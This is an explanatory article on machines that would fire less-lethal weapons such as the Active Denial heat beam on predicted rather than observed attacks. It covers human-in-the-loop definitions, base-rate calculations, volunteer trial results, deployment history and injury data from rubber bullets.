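# Automated less-lethal force triggered by predicted human action

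## What it means to use force on a prediction

Automated less-lethal force means that a machine fires a weapon meant to stop or repel a person without killing them. For example, a man might walk towards the gate of a guarded compound, faster than most people do. Cameras follow him, and a device beside the gate can fire a heat beam, an electric shock, a rubber projectile or pepper spray. He has hurt nobody and thrown nothing, but software that tracks his pace, his path and perhaps his police record calculates a high probability that he will attack. Should the machine fire before he does anything harmful?

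The trigger of such a system is the event or estimate that causes it to apply force. It can be an observed act, which is something the person has done or is doing, such as throwing, striking or firing. It can also be predicted intent, which is an estimate that the person will commit a harmful act they have not yet begun. No publicly known deployed system fires at people on predicted intent alone, so the evidence comes from related cases. Injury records and trials of a heat beam show what the weapons do to bodies. Predictive policing and behaviour screening show how well harm can be forecast, and a few installed devices show how machines already fire.

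### Less-lethal weapons

American agencies share no definition of these weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement Use of Less-than-Lethal Weapons* (2025) sets out seven different ones. The name is also disputed. The US military calls them "non-lethal", which supporters of the term say describes the goal and is not a guarantee. Most police agencies prefer "less-lethal" or "less-than-lethal", because the weapons sometimes kill. In the plainest sense, a less-lethal weapon is designed to stop or repel a person without killing, though it can still injure or kill. The National Institute of Justice, a research agency of the US Justice Department, adds the condition that the weapon is less likely to kill than conventional police weapons "when used as designed and intended". At an automated gate, the machine aims the launcher, and the launcher no longer meets that condition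 if it hits a man in the face when its makers meant it for his thigh.

Four kinds of less-lethal weapon matter here. Impact projectiles, such as rubber bullets and bean bag rounds, strike with blunt force and flatten against the body instead of entering it. Electroshock weapons send a current through the body that contracts the muscles and causes pain. The best known is the Taser, which shoots barbed electrodes from a distance. Chemical irritants, such as pepper spray and tear gas, set off pain receptors in the eyes, mouth, throat, lungs or skin. Heat beams, such as the US military's Active Denial System, use millimetre-length radio waves to heat the outer skin until the person moves away.

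A US military advisory panel, since disbanded, tried to define less-lethal weapons numerically. According to the Congressional Research Service, a weapon would qualify if it incapacitated 98% of the people it hit, left no more than 0.5% with permanent damage and killed no more than 0.5%, or one in 200.

Police regularly use less-lethal weapons in crowd control or against people who resist arrest, where a gun might not be justified, even though makers often market them as replacements for the gun. The heat beam at the gate could also be used where a rifle might not be justified. It may spare the man's life if the alternative is a rifle, but it adds an injury if a guard would otherwise have walked over and asked him his business. And because the harm looks small, a designer may let the beam fire on weaker evidence than anyone would accept for a rifle.

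### A ladder of triggers

Triggers differ in how much of the harmful act the system has already observed. The table runs from the most to the least.

| Trigger | Example at the gate | What the system must still forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Completed act | The man has thrown a petrol bomb and stands with empty hands | That he will attack again |
| Act in progress | He is beating a guard, or raising a gun at one | That the blows will go on, or that he will shoot |
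| Refusal to obey a warning | A loudspeaker orders him to stop and he walks on | That he walks on in order to attack |
| Behaviour read as intent | He walks fast with one hand inside his coat | That he will begin an attack of which he has shown no part |
| Statistical risk score | Software matches his face to a file that rates him dangerous | That he will attack at all, and that he will do it here and now |

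Defensive force depends on a prediction even after an attack, because its purpose is to prevent further harm. If a man has thrown his only bottle at guards, using a heat beam on him prevents nothing and amounts to punishment. The beam defends the guards only if he is likely to attack again.

Even an act in progress can require prediction, as in the sentence "he is raising a gun". A camera registers a moving arm and a dark object. Software classifies the object as a gun, which is a claim about the present and may be false, since the object could be a phone or an umbrella. "Raising" describes the arm's path so far and implies where it will end. The danger is the shot, which has not happened, and a man who has come to hand in a weapon also lifts it into view. This case differs from predicted intent because the harmful act has begun. The forecast covers a second or so, which leaves him little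 time to change his mind. Lawyers draw a similar boundary using imminence, the requirement that an attack be about to happen before defensive force is allowed. US military rules use hostile intent, the threat of imminent use of force, which they distinguish from a hostile act.

Refusal to obey a warning mixes observation and prediction more thoroughly. The observations can be very reliable. In *Regulating Police Robots*, Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari describe robots whose software already detects a person in a restricted area, and a microphone can confirm that the loudspeaker played its message. But to predict an attack from these facts, the system has to assume that the person heard the order, understood the language and had no innocent reason to keep going. The person may be deaf, or running after a child. An operator could avoid the prediction by firing at anyone who crosses the line, whatever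 they intend. The operator would then have to defend the force as a penalty for trespass, which is harder to justify than protection from attack.

When a system infers intent from behaviour, the observation may again be accurate, since the man really is walking fast. The inference that he intends to attack comes from a model of how other people behaved before they attacked, or from someone's theory of how attackers would behave. He would still have to make several choices before harming anyone, and he could make any of them differently. A risk score may not depend on anything he is doing at the gate. If he sees a warning light, he can slow down or show his hands, but neither changes what is in his file.

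### People in, on and out of the loop

Whether a system uses force in response to an act or a prediction is separate from whether a person approves that force. A guard can fire because he expects an attack, while an unattended device can be set to fire only after an attack begins. The human role is usually described in terms of a decision loop that runs from sensing to action. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each use of force. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system selects a target and fires without human input.

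*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes Human Rights Watch's 2012 versions of these definitions and argues that the US military should stop relying on them, because the label depends on where one draws the loop. Its main example is a driver who sets adaptive cruise control. The driver is in the loop if the process is the whole drive, and on the loop if it is only the control of speed and distance. A guard who arms the gate device at dusk and then sits down at a monitor could also be described either way. Treating each discharge as a separate process removes most of the ambiguity and puts that guard on the loop.

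DiNapoli also objects that the phrase "in the loop" sets no minimum for what the person does there. This objection is harder to resolve by defining terms. A guard who taps "approve" half a second after every alarm is in the loop, and so is one who studies the video and calls out to the man before deciding. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, makes the quick tap more likely.

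Under the Pentagon's definition, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a weapon system is autonomous if, once someone has switched it on, it can pick and attack targets without further input from its operator. The definition doesn't require the weapon to be lethal, so it covers a heat beam that picks its own targets. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) anticipates autonomous weapons in law enforcement as well as in war.

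Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, roughly equates "in the loop" with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous systems and "on the loop" with its operator-supervised ones. It also shows that the same machine can belong to either group. The defence company Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but an operator still makes the final call on each target, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. The human is in the loop because of a policy, and a change of policy could remove them. The human's role can also differ by task. Isaacs and colleagues point out that a police robot may be remotely controlled for one job, supervised for another and unsupervised on patrol. A gate device could likewise find and track people on its own and leave only the shot to a guard.

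Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the governing American policy, Directive 3000.09, does not require a human in the loop. Pentagon officials often speak as if it did. The 2012 version let human-supervised autonomous systems defend manned installations against sudden or massed attacks, but not select humans as targets. It also let autonomous systems apply certain non-lethal force against materiel. Neither permission covered a supervised heat beam that selected people at a gate. The Pentagon replaced that version in 2023, and in 2026 the White House ordered another revision within 90 days.

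### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose the detector at the gate is a good one that flags 95% of attackers and 1% of harmless people. Over some period, 100,000 people pass, and 10 of them would attack. The base rate, which is the share of monitored people who would attack, is therefore 1 in 10,000. These figures are hypothetical.

The 10 attackers set off 9.5 alarms on average, and the 99,990 harmless people set off about 1,000, all of them false positives. The positive predictive value, the share of people marked as threats who are threats, is therefore 9.5 out of about 1,009, or roughly 0.9%. A guard reviewing the alarms would see about 106 for each one set off by an attacker.

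The general formula is Bayes' rule. In words, the probability that a flagged person is an attacker equals the share of all passers-by who are attackers and set off the alarm, divided by the share who set off the alarm for any reason. With A for "would attack" and F for "the detector flags this person":

P(A | F) = P(F | A) × P(A) ÷ [P(F | A) × P(A) + P(F | not A) × P(not A)]

With the numbers in place:

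P(A | F) = (0.95 × 0.0001) ÷ (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0094

The result surprises people because this detector is right about 99% of those who pass, and it is easy to assume that it is also right about 99% of those it flags. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) attributes the error to confusing two different failure rates, and gives the example of an algorithm that searches for alien radio signals. The algorithm errs 0.1% of the time, yet the chance that a signal it picks out is really extraterrestrial is near 1%, not 99.9%. Psychologists and statisticians call this mistake the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson introduced it to computer security in 2000, and *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) repeats one of his examples, in which a disease affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test has a 1% false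 positive rate, the same proportions as at the gate.

A more sensitive detector would hardly help, because catching all 10 attackers would raise the positive predictive value only to about 1%. The false positive rate has to fall instead. For half the alarms to be right, the 99,990 harmless people can set off no more than 9.5 alarms, a false positive rate of roughly 1 in 10,500. For nine in ten alarms to be right, the rate must be about 1 in 95,000. Such rates are hard to reach. Erbacher (2022) reports in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that most machine-learning detectors of computer intrusions still had false alarm rates around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions reaching 1 in 1,000. Network traffic differs from a crowd at a gate, and detectors have improved since, but software engineers at least have plentiful records of real attacks to learn from.

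Security engineers can tolerate such rates because a false alert does little harm. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, which describes a system for detecting malicious computer commands, favors extra false positives for human analysts to sift over the risk of missing a real attack. That is sensible when an alarm only opens a file on a screen, but if it fires a weapon, a later review cannot undo the injury. In the example, a weapon that only just met the old military panel's limits could kill up to five of the thousand harmless people and permanently injure up to five more to stop nine or ten attackers.

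Prediction can be more reliable where attackers make up a larger share of the people watched. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives a general condition under which it fails. Let n be the number of people watched, q the false positive rate, r the expected number of true targets and s the share of them that the system catches. When nq is much larger than rs, the probability that a flag is correct approaches zero, even if any one person's chance of a false flag is small. At the gate, nq is about 1,000 and rs is 9.5. If the same ten attackers were in a crowd of about 960, the two would be roughly equal and half the alarms would be right. If guards had closed the road, and one in ten of the people who still approached meant to attack, the same detector would be right in about 91% of its alarms. That figure depends on the one-in-ten estimate, and attacks on any particular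 gate are so rare that its operator has little data from which to make one. How high the probability would have to be to justify force is a moral question that these calculations cannot settle.

### How much a sign is worth

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a sign appears in attackers than in harmless people. For the detector's alarm, it is 95% divided by 1%, or 95. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing a sign are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Before the alarm, the odds that a passer-by is an attacker are 1 to 9,999. After it, they are 95 to 9,999, or about 1 to 105, which is the same 0.9% probability found earlier. A likelihood ratio of 95 is strong evidence by most standards, but a sign would need a ratio of 9,999 to bring these odds to even.

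Signs at a gate are seldom independent, which limits how much a second sign can add to the first. Two independent signs that each multiply the odds by 95 would together multiply them by 9,025, bringing the probability to about 47%. But a man who is late for work walks fast, and for the same reason he may not stop for a loudspeaker. When one innocent cause produces both signs, multiplying them counts the same evidence twice.

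Observed acts are better evidence of an attack because harmless people almost never perform them. If half of all attackers raise a gun at the guard and one harmless person in a million does, the likelihood ratio is 500,000 and the probability of an attack is about 98%. If the camera also mistakes a phone or an umbrella for a raised gun in one harmless person out of 10,000, the ratio drops to about 5,000 and the probability to about a third. These numbers are invented too, but they show that waiting for an act solves the problem of rare attackers only if the machine recognises the act with very few mistakes.

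Soldiers with rifles have also had to use force on a prediction. Oppel (2010) reported in the *New York Times* that shootings at military checkpoints and from passing convoys in Afghanistan had killed 30 Afghans and wounded 80 since the previous summer, and that none of the victims had proved to be a danger. General Stanley McChrystal, then the senior American and NATO commander there, told troops that they had to make "very rapid decisions in often very unclear situations". *Talking Points Memo*'s "We've Shot 'An Amazing Number Of People' Who Were Not Threats" reports him saying that he knew of no case in more than nine months in which soldiers had hurt someone in such an encounter and the vehicle had turned out to contain a suicide bomb or weapons, and that many of the vehicles had held families.

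If those soldiers had been no better than the illustrative detector at identifying attackers, about one of the 110 people they hit would have been an attacker, so a count of zero is unsurprising. The comparison is rough because victims often shared a vehicle, and the tally leaves out drivers who turned back at a warning, some of whom may have meant harm. Soldiers could at least search a vehicle for a bomb, but an unarmed man driven back from a gate by a heat beam carries nothing that would show what he was going to do. The device's log would look the same whether or not he had come to attack.

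## The Active Denial System trials

The heat beam at the imagined gate is modeled on the US military's Active Denial System. Researchers and soldiers have tested the system on volunteers for more than two decades, and *New Technology Offers Urban Ops Advantage*, an article on the website of the Pentagon's non-lethal weapons office, reports more than 13,000 exposures. In the published trials a human operator aimed and fired, so the results show what the beam does to people after someone has chosen them as targets. The trials are also relevant to predicting intent, because Pentagon officials have argued that the beam can help reveal whether a person means to attack.

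### How the beam works

A transmitter produces 95-gigahertz radio waves, with a wavelength of about 3 millimetres, and an antenna focuses them into a beam that can cover a whole person. The waves pass through clothing and stop in the outer 1/64 inch (about 0.4 millimetres) of skin, where they turn into heat close to the nerve endings that sense pain. The person feels something like the blast from an open oven and moves away, and the heating stops once they are out of the beam.

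*A Narrative Summary and Independent Assessment of the Active Denial System* (Kenny, Ziskin and colleagues, 2008) reports that people move away when their skin is slightly above 43 to 44 °C, that first-degree burns begin at about 51 °C, and that second-degree burns, which blister, begin at about 58 °C. The weapon's safety depends on the gap of about 14 °C between the temperature at which people move away and the temperature at which their skin blisters. If a person stays in the beam, their skin crosses that gap in seconds.

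The version that the military received in 2004 is mounted on a truck. Its operator sits in the passenger seat, watches video and infrared images, and measures the distance to the target with a laser. He steers the antenna with a joystick, chooses one of four power levels and a duration from one to six seconds, and pulls a trigger. The power setting has to suit the distance because the beam is strongest at a point called the Fresnel maximum, where a setting that is safe farther away can cause burns. A machine that replaced the operator would have to choose the target, the moment to fire, the power and the duration.

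Military planners listed six uses for the beam, including perimeter defence. The beam's main attraction was its range. The truck version reaches about 1,000 metres, while Kenny and colleagues put the limit for rubber bullets and similar rounds at about 75 metres.

### Trials on volunteers, 2003 to 2006

Kenny and colleagues formed an advisory panel of seven specialists, most of them university scientists, who reviewed the Air Force's research three times. The Joint Non-Lethal Weapons Directorate, the Pentagon office in charge of the beam, paid for the review. This funding is relevant because the panel's praise is warm, but its report also gives counts of exposures and injuries that a reader can check.

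The first field assessment took place at Kirtland Air Force Base, New Mexico, in September 2003. Operators fired 636 shots at 35 volunteers. Five had symptoms that lasted more than 24 hours, including pain, redness around the eye, conjunctivitis and, in one case, tiny blisters on an eyelid. Another fifteen reported tenderness, tingling or warmth that lasted from 15 minutes to two or three hours. The medical monitor judged every reaction minor.

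The military then demonstrated the truck version at three other bases, in scenarios that were meant to resemble real operations.

| Place and date | Scenario | Exposures | Reported blisters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creech Air Force Base, Nevada, August 2005 | Perimeter security and urban | 914 | Small ankle blisters on two people |
| Fort Benning, Georgia, September 2005 | Urban | 1,462 | One on a shin |
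| Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, April 2006 | Maritime | 474 | One very small one on a gum |

These exposures add up to 2,850, but Kenny and colleagues write that the three demonstrations produced over 3,500, on more than 200 volunteers. They do not explain the gap of at least 650. They may have counted the 636 shots from Kirtland by mistake, but that would bring the total only to 3,486, and those shots came from an earlier machine.

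In the itemised figures, four people blistered in 2,850 exposures, or about one in 700. The panel's summary gives a rate of fewer than one small injury per 1,000 exposures, perhaps because it counts other trials too. Both rates are low, but each volunteer was exposed many times, so the risk per person was higher than the risk per exposure. If there were only slightly more than 200 volunteers, nearly 2% blistered.

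The Creech trial is the closest to the imagined gate. Its scenarios concerned entry control points, according to *DOD Demonstrates Nonlethal, Directed-energy Prototypes*, a news story from DVIDS, the US military's media service. Operators fired 65 times and produced 914 exposures, an average of 14 per firing. A beam wide enough to cover a man will also heat people beside or behind him, so a correct decision to fire at one person in a queue could still hurt others near him.

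The organisers also surveyed 882 people associated with the demonstrations, and 99% agreed that the weapon was an effective deterrent in crowd control. People who help to demonstrate a weapon are a poor sample for that question, and the measurements of how volunteers moved are better evidence. In the field, volunteers left the beam at skin temperatures about 10 °C lower than in the laboratory, where the beam was narrower. When researchers bounced the beam off the ground, peak skin temperature rose by 10.9 °C, compared with 7.4 °C for a direct shot at the back, and volunteers responded sooner. The researchers concluded that the faster escape made up for the extra heat, but this applies only to people who can escape.

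### The burn at Moody Air Force Base

The most serious injury that Kenny and colleagues describe happened on 4 April 2007 at Moody Air Force Base in Georgia. The 820th Security Forces Group, a unit that guards air bases, was training with the truck version and evaluating it in field scenarios. A volunteer airman stood at or near the Fresnel maximum, where the beam is strongest. Operators can use the beam safely at that distance if they lower the power and shorten the shot, but this operator used the wrong settings. The airman suffered second-degree burns on his legs, covering about 8% of his body.

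A local hospital sent him to a burn centre in Augusta. Staff there removed the damaged skin and covered the wounds with pigskin as a temporary dressing. He left after two days. The military gave him 30 days' leave, but he chose to return to duty within two weeks. Some redness remained when the panel reported ten months after the accident.

Investigators repeated the shot on a test board that heats much as skin does. They found that blisters were predictable from those settings, and that the unit had not followed the training and safety procedures. They recommended more training, clearer procedures and changes to the software. *Hegseth approves testing of "heat ray" at the border* (Scribner, 2026) mentions one earlier burn, a blister from a laboratory accident in 1999.

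The Moody accident is a good argument for automating part of the weapon. A rangefinder already measured the distance, and software could have blocked a setting that was dangerous at that range. A computer is likely to apply such a rule more reliably than a trainee under pressure. But the rule only controls how strongly the beam strikes and doesn't help decide whether to use it on someone at all.

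### The Silent Guardian tests

The American defence company Raytheon built a smaller version called Silent Guardian, whose beam covers about a third of the area. *Thermal and Behavioral Effects of Exposure to 30-kW, 95-GHz Millimeter Wave Energy* (Parker, Nelson and colleagues, 2017) describes the Air Force's tests of it. The report, which was classified until 2013, gives the beam's power at each distance, which secrecy rules had kept out of the 2008 panel's report on the larger system.

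The first experiment measured how much power it takes to move people. Volunteers stood still 238 metres from the transmitter, waited until the heat became intolerable and then stepped sideways. No shot lasted more than three seconds. The researchers raised the power round by round until 90% of the volunteers left before the shot ended, which took 3.03 watts per square centimetre. The larger beam needs only 2.2, probably because it heats more skin. Of 21 recruits, 13 completed the experiment, all of them men. With a group that small, one volunteer's decision to stay or leave changed the share who left by almost eight percentage points.

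In the second experiment, volunteers tried to do something while the operator tried to stop them. Each person did four trials, two with the beam and two without, and did not know in advance which was which. The operator could fire for three seconds at a time, with two-second pauses, and the volunteers could step or duck behind plywood that blocked the beam.

Twenty people threw tennis balls at a target, as a rioter might throw stones. In 30 seconds they threw 22.4 balls on average without the beam and 15.1 with it. Their accuracy fell from 69% to 56%. Together, the two effects cut hits by a little under half.

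Eleven people stood in the open and aimed a laser mounted on a mock rifle. The laser dot was off target 91% of the time when the Active Denial System was used against them and 1% of the time when it wasn't. Because the system's heat beam paused between bursts, it could have been on them for at most 60% of the trial, so the disruption outlasted the heat. The effect was weaker for 19 people who knelt behind a low barrier and faced a lower-power beam. They were off target 41% of the time and recovered quickly when each burst ended.

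In another test at lower power, nineteen volunteers had to carry a mock bomb to a hole, connect its wires and bury it. The beam slowed them by 23.6 seconds on average but made no statistically significant difference to whether they succeeded. They buried the bomb properly in 28 of 38 trials with the beam and 32 of 38 without. Most of them finished the task while the beam heated their skin, even though they weren't serving any cause.

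These tests support using the beam in response to an observed act, especially one that needs a steady hand. They do not show how much harm an attacker could do before the machine reacted, because the operator tried to fire as soon as each trial began. A guard who waits for a man to raise a rifle may be too late to prevent the first shot, which the 91% figure does not cover.

The two experiments produced three blister incidents. Two volunteers in the first had blisters under 5 millimetres across. In the second, a mock rifle reflected the beam onto the upper arm of the volunteer holding it, causing a blister 3 centimetres long that took two weeks to heal. The researchers halted the study, moved the target so that the shooter's body would shield his arm, and reduced the power. They had asked the volunteer to hold the rifle, but a metal tool or a walking frame might reflect the beam in a similar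 way.

Parker and colleagues also calculated what happens when a target approaches. A person running at 6 metres per second from 250 metres away covers 60 metres in 10 seconds. Over that distance the beam's strength rises from 3.03 to 5.0 watts per square centimetre, and a three-second shot then exceeds the safety limit. The operator has to keep measuring the distance and reducing the power, another task that software could do well.

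Parker and colleagues were more cautious about automatic tracking, in which the beam would follow a moving person without the operator's help. Nobody knew how people would behave when they could no longer limit their own exposure. They recommended research on this before anyone took the idea much further, and expected automatic tracking to need a new legal and policy review.

An automated device at a gate would probably need such tracking to hit a moving person. Tracking would also change the basis of the safety figures, because people in the trials ended their own exposure by stepping aside. If the beam follows them, the software controls when the exposure ends. Parker and colleagues put the threshold for a second-degree burn at 20 to 30 joules per square centimetre. On a simple calculation that ignores cooling, a person followed by the beam would reach the lower figure in about nine seconds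 at the larger system's working power and in under seven at Silent Guardian's.

### Whether the beam can reveal intent

Pentagon officials have claimed that the beam helps to establish whether perceived hostile intent is real. LeVine, who oversaw the programme as a senior official of the Joint Non-Lethal Weapons Directorate, made the official case for it as a clear warning at long range. For example, guards at a gate who cannot tell whether an approaching man is lost or hostile could heat his skin for a second or two. By this reasoning, he will turn back if he is lost, and if he keeps coming, the guards have some evidence that he is hostile.

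How much they have learned depends on how much more likely an attacker is to stay than a harmless person. Suppose that every attacker stays and 10% of harmless people do too, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. If 1 person in 10,000 is an attacker, Bayes' rule raises the probability that someone who stays is an attacker to only about 1 in 1,000. Among 100,000 passers-by, all 10 attackers would stay, and so would 9,999 harmless people. The beam would also have hurt the 89,991 harmless people who left.

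Guards would not heat everyone, so a fairer test applies the beam only to people the illustrative detector has already flagged. If a tenth of the roughly 1,000 harmless people in that group stay in the beam, the guards face 9.5 attackers and about 100 harmless people. The beam adds useful information, raising the probability that a person is an attacker from 0.9% to nearly 9% for those who stay, but ten of every eleven of them would still be harmless. That probability would be lower if harmless people's haste both set off the detector and kept them moving through the pain.

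The 10% figure is only an illustration, and the trials don't provide a measured one to replace it. At the power chosen for Silent Guardian, 10% of volunteers stayed for the full three seconds, but the researchers had asked them to hold still for as long as they could bear it. People at a gate have no such instruction, so more of them might leave. But the volunteers also knew what was causing the heat and which way to step. The beam is silent and invisible, so someone who has never heard of it might freeze, fall, or run towards the gate.

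The assumption that every attacker stays favors the official claim, but it conflicts with the main argument for the weapon. Officials describe the urge to flee as a reflex that people can hardly resist. If that is right, the beam also repels attackers, and the ratio falls. If it drove off 90% of attackers and 90% of harmless people, staying would be no evidence of intent. Staying can indicate intent only if determination overcomes the pain. The mock bombers' behavior suggests that it sometimes does, though they knew that each shot would end within three seconds and that a medical observer was watching.

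An attacker who does turn back may return by another road, after the guards have recorded him as harmless.

Defenders of the beam can reasonably reply that a warning can be worth giving even if it reveals little about intent, because it gives guards more time. A person running at 6 metres per second crosses the 75-metre range of a rubber bullet in about 12 seconds. At the same speed, covering 1,000 metres takes nearly three minutes, which guards could use to call out, look more closely or take cover. The heat also reaches people who cannot hear or understand a loudspeaker, though they cannot tell from it what the guards want.

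The beam may also replace gunfire. Soldiers shot harmless Afghans at checkpoints and from convoys, and painful heat would have wronged them far less than a bullet did. The military has used warning devices to try to prevent such shootings before. In Popular Science, the defence analyst Mark Cancian recalls that troops at checkpoints in Iraq used a powerful directional loudspeaker so that people in noisy cars would hear instructions and, he hoped, not get shot.

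That loudspeaker served the same purpose without burning anyone, so the beam has to be compared with other warnings as well as with rifles. The beam also might not have reached many of the victims in Afghanistan, who were in vehicles. Two centimetres of plywood stopped Silent Guardian's beam, and the volunteers in those tests were in the open or behind a barrier, never inside a car.

The reply is strongest when guards have already tried gentler warnings and would otherwise shoot. It supports firing the beam to turn a person back, but not building a machine that moves automatically from the beam to a rifle, because that machine would treat his failure to turn back as proof that he is an attacker.

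### What the volunteers had that a stranger would lack

Doctors examined the Kirtland volunteers in advance and excluded anyone with a metal implant, a skin condition, glasses or contact lenses. Machine Design's *Non-Lethal Ray-Gun Will Have You Running for Cover* notes that volunteers also removed metal objects that might cause hot spots, and that this raised doubts about safety in the field, where nobody takes such precautions. Kenny and colleagues later addressed part of this concern, reporting that neither glasses nor contact lenses increased the danger.

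Safety is harder to establish for the eyes. Machine Design cites a study in which exposure to 2 watts per square centimetre for three seconds could damage the corneas of rhesus monkeys. The larger beam needs slightly more, 2.2 watts for the same time, to repel 90% of people. The panel answered that people blink as soon as they feel the heat, and that someone would have to hold their eyes open to suffer damage. As with the skin, the safety of the eyes depends on a normal reflex, and a person who is unconscious, restrained or pinned in a crowd may be unable to protect himself in the usual way.

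The Silent Guardian volunteers were adults who served in the forces or came from military families. They knew the beam might strike them, and a plywood shield stood less than two metres away. A medical observer checked their skin after every trial and made sure any redness had gone before the next. Parker and colleagues recognised how artificial this was and proposed a further live-fire trial in which participants could move freely and invent their own ways to defeat the weapon.

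*Directed Energy Devices*, by the civil liberties organisation ACLU, makes the broader complaint that nobody has tested these weapons transparently and appropriately. The charge of secrecy was fair in 2008, when the panel could not publish the beam's range, width or power at the target. It is weaker now that the Air Force has released those figures for Silent Guardian. Thousands of test exposures give a good idea of what a short shot does to a healthy adult who can step aside, but much less idea of what it does to children, frail people or anyone who cannot get away.

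The trials did not test the choice of target, which is their biggest omission for automated force. The Silent Guardian operator knew before each trial whether to fire, and every volunteer had agreed to be a target. Nobody mixed attackers with harmless passers-by and asked an operator or a computer to decide which of them to hit, so the published results could not have contained false positives. A low blister rate, sometimes offered as evidence that the weapon is safe to use, measures only the harm per shot. The harm that an automated gate would do also depends on how many people it shoots by mistake, which cannot be estimated from the trials.

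### From Afghanistan to the US border

The military sent the system to Afghanistan in 2010, the year the checkpoint shootings became news, and brought it home within months without using it. Correctional News' *Less-than-Lethal Active Denial Systems* attributes the withdrawal to officials' political fears that the Taliban would use the system for propaganda and that people would see it as an instrument of torture. The beam's apparent advantages added to the concern about torture, because a weapon that causes great pain and usually leaves no mark also leaves little proof of abuse. Because the military withdrew the system, there is no operational record to show whether the beam would have saved anyone from being shot.

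In the same year, the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department announced that it would test a smaller Raytheon device at the Pitchess Detention Center, a jail north of the city. Deputies would have aimed it with a joystick to break up fights between inmates. They would have used it in response to an observed act, and a person would have approved each shot. Even so, the plan was contentious, partly because an inmate in a locked dormitory has few places to go, and it did not go ahead. Correctional News reports that the military initiative also came to a halt. According to Physicians for Human Rights' *health impacts of crowd control weapons directed energy devices*, Raytheon also marketed Silent Guardian directly to police and private security providers.

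The Army found the effect useful but, as *New Technology Offers Urban Ops Advantage* explains, did not need a separate vehicle with a range of 1,000 metres. In 2018 staff at the Department of Homeland Security discussed using the beam on migrants travelling towards the southern border, but Kirstjen Nielsen, then the department's secretary, refused. In June 2020 a military police officer asked whether the National Guard in Washington had the system, hours before the authorities cleared protesters from a square near the White House.

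The Joint Intermediate Force Capabilities Office, the Pentagon's non-lethal weapons office, took up the border again in *Directed Energy Weapons* (2025), which recommends the technology to border agents. The article says the weapons bring compliance "without injury", but the office's own trials caused burns and blisters. It also recommends the weapons for use on people who approach restricted areas "aggressively or non-compliantly". "Aggressively" may describe the start of an attack, but "non-compliantly" also covers someone who has only disobeyed an order.

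A year later the Department of Homeland Security asked to borrow a system, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth agreed. Acosta (2026) published the leaked memo, dated 23 September 2026, in *Leaked DOD Memo Reveals Controversial “Heat Ray” Weapon Approved for Use*. *Pentagon grants DHS permission to test heat ray weapon for potential use* (Cohen and Alvarez, 2026) describes narrower terms than Acosta's headline. The department may keep one system for seven months to test it and develop tactics for possible operations at the southern border. Scribner adds that this permission is not deployment, and that in late October it was unclear whether the department would ever use the weapon there.

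The published terms do not suggest that software would choose the targets. The memo bars Pentagon personnel from operating the system and makes Homeland Security solely responsible for how its agents use it. According to Cohen and Alvarez, Homeland Security's request did not specify where or how the department would test the weapon or how agents might eventually use it. The department will therefore have to write its own rule on whether an agent may fire at someone who has only failed to stop.

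## Injuries from less-lethal weapons in real use

An agent or machine that fires at everyone who fails to stop will sometimes hit a harmless person. How badly that person is hurt depends on the weapon. The heat beam has no operational record, but police have used rubber bullets, Tasers and tear gas for decades, and doctors, journalists and economists have studied the results. Most people hit recover from minor injuries. Some go blind or die, but the exact rate is unknown because few governments count how often police use the weapons.

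### The military's measure of harm

The Pentagon judges these weapons by their "risk of significant injury". The Department of Defense's *Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW) Human Effects Characterization* (2012) defines this as a weapon's potential to directly cause death, permanent injury or any injury that needs more than basic first aid, which includes a fractured skull but not a bruise. The policy allows some risk. Developers set an acceptable level for each weapon, and military testers then check whether the weapon meets it.

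The estimate assumes that soldiers use the weapon as intended, as Rush (2018) explains in *Risk of Significant Injury Parameters for Non-Lethal Weapons Solutions*. The estimate also describes a group of people, not any individual in it, so a commander can learn little about the risk to a frail old woman from a figure calculated for healthy young men. The Pentagon grades the evidence behind each estimate on a nine-level scale, from theoretical analysis up to data from fielded weapons. It does not require a weapon to reach any particular level, so a weapon can enter service before anyone has checked the estimate against real use.

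Reporters led by the Associated Press investigated more than 1,000 deaths that followed police force not meant to kill, and found that officers had breached safety guidelines in three or more ways in roughly 440 of them. Because the reporters looked only at deaths, their figure does not show how common such breaches are when everyone survives. It suggests, though, that risk estimates that assume correct use leave out much of the danger.

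### Impact projectiles

In *Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings* (2017), Haar, Iacopino and colleagues reviewed 27 years of research on rubber bullets, plastic bullets, bean bag rounds and similar munitions. The 26 studies they included described 1,984 people, of whom 53 died and 300 had permanent disabilities, mostly lost sight or abdominal injuries that required removal of the spleen or a colostomy. The survivors had 2,135 injuries, 71% of which were severe enough to need professional medical care.

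The outcome depended heavily on where the projectile struck. Of 310 eye injuries, 261 caused permanent blindness, while only 7 of 738 injuries to the arms and legs, about 1%, caused a permanent disability. Hits to the head or neck accounted for 26 of the 53 deaths and more than 80% of the disabilities.

Of the 1,984 people injured by rubber bullets in the 26 studies that Haar and colleagues reviewed, 53 died, or about 3%. The reviewers do not treat this as the death rate for everyone hit, because people enter a medical study only after they have been hurt, and those with only a bruise usually go home. Some of the studies also selected the worst cases. One covered 154 people with eye injuries, all of them permanently disabled, who made up more than half of the review's 300 disabled people. Another examined only fatal injuries and supplied 17 of the 53 deaths. By contrast, a study of 612 people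 treated at a small hospital in Gaza recorded one death and no permanent disability.

Nobody knows how many people the projectiles hit, so a true rate can't be calculated. Fifty-three deaths would fall within the old military panel's limit of one in 200 only if the projectiles had hit at least 10,600 people.

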